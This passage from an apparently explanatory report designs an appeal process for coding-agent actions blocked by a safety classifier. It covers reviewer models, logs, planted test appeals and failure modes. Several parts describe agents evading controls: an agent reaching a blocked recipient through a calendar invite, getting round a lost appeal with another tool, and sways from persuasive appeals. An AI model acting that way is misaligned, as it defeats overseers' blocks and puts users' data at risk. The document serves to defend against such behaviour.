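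Undoing an action can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what a colleague had written since. So an action may stop being reversible once other people build on the result, and a program has to check for later changes before it restores anything.

### From block to correction

The whole procedure has eight steps:

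1. The classifier blocks the command. Before the agent hears of it, the software saves the command, what it would change and the current version of the policy under one identifier. The block stays in force unless a reviewer reverses it.
2. The agent receives the identifier, the class, and every rule the command broke, without the thresholds. If the classifier timed out or gave an unreadable answer, the software reports a fault instead, and the agent may try once more.
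3. The agent spends up to ten minutes looking for a safer route. It may list the branches for the developer, but it may not pursue the same effect with another tool. If the safer route is good enough, the case closes and the log marks the block as unappealed.
4. Otherwise, if the class allows it, the agent may appeal in the developer's name within 15 minutes of the block. If only the principal may appeal, the agent drafts the form and the developer has two working days to file it. Each block gets one appeal, which the developer can withdraw.
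5. A program checks the facts, and then a reviewer decides. For an agent's appeal, the reviewer is a different model in a new session, with a limit of two minutes. For a developer's appeal, it is a member of the security team with no stake in the task, who has four working hours. If a half-finished job is causing damage, the person on call decides within 15 minutes.
6. The reviewer reverses the block, upholds it, or finds the evidence insufficient, in which case the block stands. A reversal covers that exact action, once, within the next hour. The software runs the action only if its targets haven't changed since the check.
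7. The software logs the decision and what happened next. If the time limit passes without a decision, the block stands, and the log marks the appeal as undecided rather than lost.
8. Every reversal goes to the person responsible for the classifier, who has five working days to correct the cause or record why no correction is needed.

The exact time limits are judgement calls. The agent's filing deadline is short because the repository may change, while the developer's is long because people sleep and take days off.

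The appeal step has a precedent in *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for coding agents, such as removing temporary files before finishing, and checks the agents' work against them. An agent that disputes a judgement can appeal once for each result it hands to the user, and must supply evidence. A separate model call upholds the judgement, overturns it or leaves it uncertain. Overturning the judgement clears the output only while it remains unchanged, and does not alter the rule.

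Most of those rules are preferences, so a mistaken reversal usually annoys a user rather than causing lost work. The company should still copy both limits. If winning an appeal also loosened the rule, one mistaken reversal could let through every similar action afterwards, so a person decides on corrections separately in step 8.

The right correction depends on the cause. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to describe a destination as trusted if the agent needs it throughout a task, and to add an exception for a command they always want to allow. OpenAI warns against teaching the reviewer to approve a constant stream of ordinary requests, and recommends first adjusting what the agent may do without review. Rules about sensitive tools are also worth checking. In *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a classifier for agents' actions, 43.6% of the 307 wrongful flags were for harmless uses of such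 tools.

A correction can also go too far. Before a new check goes live in TellOnce, the system writes three to nine examples, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. If any label differs from the expected answer, the check goes back for revision. The company can draw better examples from its own log. A corrected classifier should allow the actions that reviewers rightly released and still block those they rightly kept blocked.

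### The form and the log

The agent fills in as little of the form as possible:

| Field | Who fills it in | Entry for the fourteen branches |
|---|---|---|
| Block identifier | The software | 20417 |
| Action and effect | The software, from the record of the block | Delete 14 named branches, each at a stated commit |
| Principal | The software, from the login | The developer |
| Ground for the appeal | The agent, from a fixed list | "An exception in the policy covers this" |
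| The principal's words | The agent picks a message and the software copies it in full | "Please delete the old branches we've already merged" |
| Facts to check | The agent, up to five, each with a place to look | All 14 are merged, according to the hosting service's records |
| Way to undo the action | The software | Backup of all 14, made at 18:05 |
| Harm from waiting | The agent, from a fixed list | None |

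The other grounds on the list are that the rule doesn't apply, that the principal asked for exactly this action, and that the classifier lacked a fact. Agents get no field for an argument, which limits how much a persuasive agent can sway the decision. A developer who files an appeal also gets a text box, because a person will read it and can ask questions.

Quoting the principal matters because permission often exists only in an ordinary sentence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 test runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised a recipient in free text, but the system didn't use free text for its list of approved recipients. The software should copy the whole message, since a summary can drop a condition. Sankar and colleagues found that their policy checker let some actions through because of faulty approval records, including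 one that left out the user's payment limit.

The program marks each claimed fact as true, false or unknown. A false claim should end the agent's appeal, and an unknown one should go to the reviewer marked as unknown. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* describes a system with similar defaults. It refuses an action if the agent declares one tool and proposes another, and sends the action to review if the server lacks the evidence to check a claim.

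The log entry grows as the case moves along:

| When the software writes it | What it holds |
|---|---|
| At the block | Identifier, time, agent, session, principal, the command with secrets removed, its effect, the rules it broke, the class, and the versions of the policy and classifier |
| At the appeal | Who filed, the ground, the quoted message, and the result of each check |
| At the decision | The reviewer (a named person, or a model and its version), the outcome, the reasons and the time taken |
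| After the decision | What the action changed, or that nothing ran |
| At the correction | What somebody changed in the classifier and which tests it passed, or why nobody changed anything |

Codex already records part of this. According to *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), its review object has fields for the outcome, the risk level, how far the user authorised the action, and the reviewer's rationale. An appeal log also has to connect those fields to the original block and the fix. Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete log is an attractive target because it collects instructions, personal data and details of permissions. The company should limit who can read it and delete old entries on a schedule.

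The log is useful only if it is complete. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that saves each decision before giving the answer and refuses to answer if it can't save. Shaw crashed, froze and disconnected its parts in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and found no delivered decision missing from the log. With a faster setting that confirmed decisions before they were safely on disk, five crashes lost seven decisions. The log's tamper check still passed every time, because losing the newest entries doesn't break the chain between the remaining records.

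Even in the safer version, 287 recorded decisions never reached the software that requested them, and 4,548 arrived too late to use. A recorded approval therefore doesn't prove that the action ran, so the log needs a separate entry for the result.

Shaw's system, running on one laptop, typically handled about 58 decisions a second for a single customer. A company with 200,000 checks a month averages less than one every ten seconds, so speed shouldn't be a problem. The drawback is that the agents can't take any action that requires a check while the log is down.

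### One month of appeals

Suppose the company's classifier checks 200,000 actions a month, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. At the error rates used earlier, it blocks 166 of the 200 dangerous actions and misses 34. It also wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions, or about 800.

If half of the blocks of each kind end in a safer route, a smaller share than Trębacz and colleagues report for Codex, 400 wrongful and 83 rightful blocks remain. If somebody appeals all of them and the reviewer has an r of 0.9 and an f of 0.1, the company restores 360 legitimate actions and wrongly releases about eight dangerous ones.

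Appeals raise the number of dangerous actions that get through from 34 to about 42. Those eight are few compared with 360, but they increase the total by roughly a quarter. Whether that is acceptable depends on which eight they are, and without the three classes they could be any of the 83.

The table divides the same blocks among the classes. The split is invented, but it reflects that dangerous actions are probably irreversible more often than harmless ones.

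| Class | Wrongful blocks | Restored | Rightful blocks | Wrongly released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never appealable | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Appealable only by the principal | 80 | 72 | 30 | 3 |
| Open to the agent | 300 | 270 | 33 | 3 |
| Total | 400 | 342 | 83 | 6 |

The classes leave 18 more legitimate actions blocked and prevent two mistaken releases a month. This tradeoff is good because those two releases would have allowed actions like sending source code to a stranger. Of the six mistaken releases that remain, the company can undo three. The other three are more worrying, but a person will have looked at each of them.

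This depends on the security team deciding the developers' appeals. If developers decided their own appeals and approved as readily as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, f would be about 0.85, and they would release about 25 of the 30 dangerous actions instead of three. At ten minutes each, the 110 appeals in this class would take the security team about 18 hours a month. Developers won't file all 110, so the team would have less work and more wrongful blocks would stand.

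Correcting the classifier may do more good than the appeals themselves. Suppose one badly written rule causes 160 of the 800 wrongful blocks. Appeals would restore at most 72 of those actions each month, after a delay, while correcting the rule would prevent all 160 blocks.

### Measuring whether it works

A manager will probably look first at the overturn rate, which is 79% in the example because reviewers reverse 348 of the 443 appealable blocks. The rate could fall to 70% because the company improved the classifier and halved the number of wrongful blocks, or because the reviewer got worse and r dropped from 0.9 to 0.8. The first change spares developers 400 wrongful blocks a month, while the second leaves 38 more legitimate actions blocked. The rate also depends on how readily agents appeal, as it does on social platforms.

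Planted appeals can separate these causes. The company builds cases with known answers, half of them wrongful blocks and half rightful, and mixes them in with the real ones. The share of wrongful blocks that the reviewer reverses estimates r, and the share of rightful blocks reversed estimates f. With about 140 cases of each kind, the company could measure an r of 0.9 and an f of 0.1 to within five percentage points.

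A model can decide that many cases in an afternoon. If the security team decided 12 of each kind a month, it would get through 144 of each in a year and spend about four extra hours a month. Reversing a planted case should not run anything, just as approving the planted command did nothing in Anthropic's study of testers.

Planted cases have to look real, or the reviewer will learn to recognise them. The best source is probably old appeals with one decisive fact changed, such as whether the team had merged a branch. The people who tune the reviewer shouldn't have access to the answers.

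It also helps to score how bad each mistaken reversal would have been. On Anthropic's 0-to-10 scale, an action like overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and causing irreversible harm to the whole company scores 10. A reviewer who wrongly releases one action scored 9 is worse than one who wrongly releases eight actions scored 0, even though the second reviewer has the higher f.

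Planted appeals don't test blocks that nobody contests, so the company should also audit a random sample of those. In the example, most unappealed blocks are wrongful, but the safer route usually worked and little was lost. The audit should focus on how often an agent dropped work that the policy allowed. *AgentGuard* (2026), which tests guardrails for coding agents, identifies this as the main remaining problem and reports that 55 runs lost some harmless work after a guardrail intervened.

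If about 5% of unappealed blocks lead to such a loss, the sample needed to estimate that share to within two percentage points is

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456.

The company in the example would have only about 480 unappealed blocks a month, so it could spread the audit over a quarter and examine about 150 a month. At five minutes per block, the full audit of 456 blocks would take 38 hours.

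The company should measure the time from the block to a decision and report it separately for each class. In the example, three-quarters of appeals go to a model that answers in seconds, so the overall median would look good even if every developer waited two days. The company also has to count undecided appeals, or the figure would improve whenever the slowest cases ran out of time.

Repeat filings are harder to count, because an agent can pursue the same end in many ways. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that needs approval to email outsiders, but instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar sends them the details. The architecture therefore ties approval to the capability (sending information outside), whatever tool the agent uses. The company can count repeats the same way, by looking for later attempts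 in the same session to use the same capability on the same target. This count also measures whether agents accept a lost appeal.

Before the first real appeal, the company should try to break the procedure on a copy of its systems:

- Win an appeal, add a commit to one branch, and confirm that the software refuses to delete it.
- Disconnect the hosting service during a review and check that the block stands.
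- Stop the log's database and check that no blocked action runs.
- Lose an appeal, reword it, and confirm that the software treats it as the same case.

Each test should also run once with the safeguard switched off, to show that the test can fail. Shaw did this with the faster setting. Without that comparison, the 70 clean runs might only have meant that the checker couldn't detect a missing record.

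### Failures and remedies

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents appeal everything | They appeal rightful blocks as often as wrongful ones | Change the prompt or model, and limit lost appeals per principal |
| Agents give up too early | The audit finds abandoned work that the policy allowed | Give fuller reasons for blocks and list the options that remain |
| The reviewer is too lenient | It reverses planted rightful blocks | Replace the reviewer, and let only principals appeal until the new one passes |
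| The reviewer repeats the classifier's mistakes | It upholds planted wrongful blocks | Supply the missing facts, and use another model with a separately written prompt |
| An approval loses a condition | The action exceeds an amount or reaches a target that the principal's message ruled out | Copy the whole message and have a program compare the limits |
| The agent gets round a lost appeal | A later action has the same effect through another tool | Block the capability for that target, and alert the developer |
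| A reversible action turns out not to be | A practice restoration fails or erases somebody's later work | Move the action to a stricter class |
| The log has gaps | The hosting service's history contains a deletion with no matching entry | Save each decision before giving the answer, and refuse if saving fails |
| Nobody fixes the classifier | Reviewers keep reversing blocks under the same rule | Name one person responsible for each rule and report missed deadlines |
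| A fix goes too far | The classifier allows old cases that reviewers rightly upheld | Restore the previous version |
| Appeals go undecided | The number that pass their time limit rises | Add reviewers, but never release an action because time ran out |

A reviewer that is too lenient may be the hardest of these to notice, because developers get their actions through, decisions come quickly and nobody complains until something important disappears. The company should therefore set a threshold in advance. If the true f is 10%, a reviewer will reverse about 14 of 140 planted rightful blocks, and more than 21 only about 2% of the time. If it reverses 22 or more, the software should automatically suspend agents' appeals and leave every block in force until a person has found the cause.
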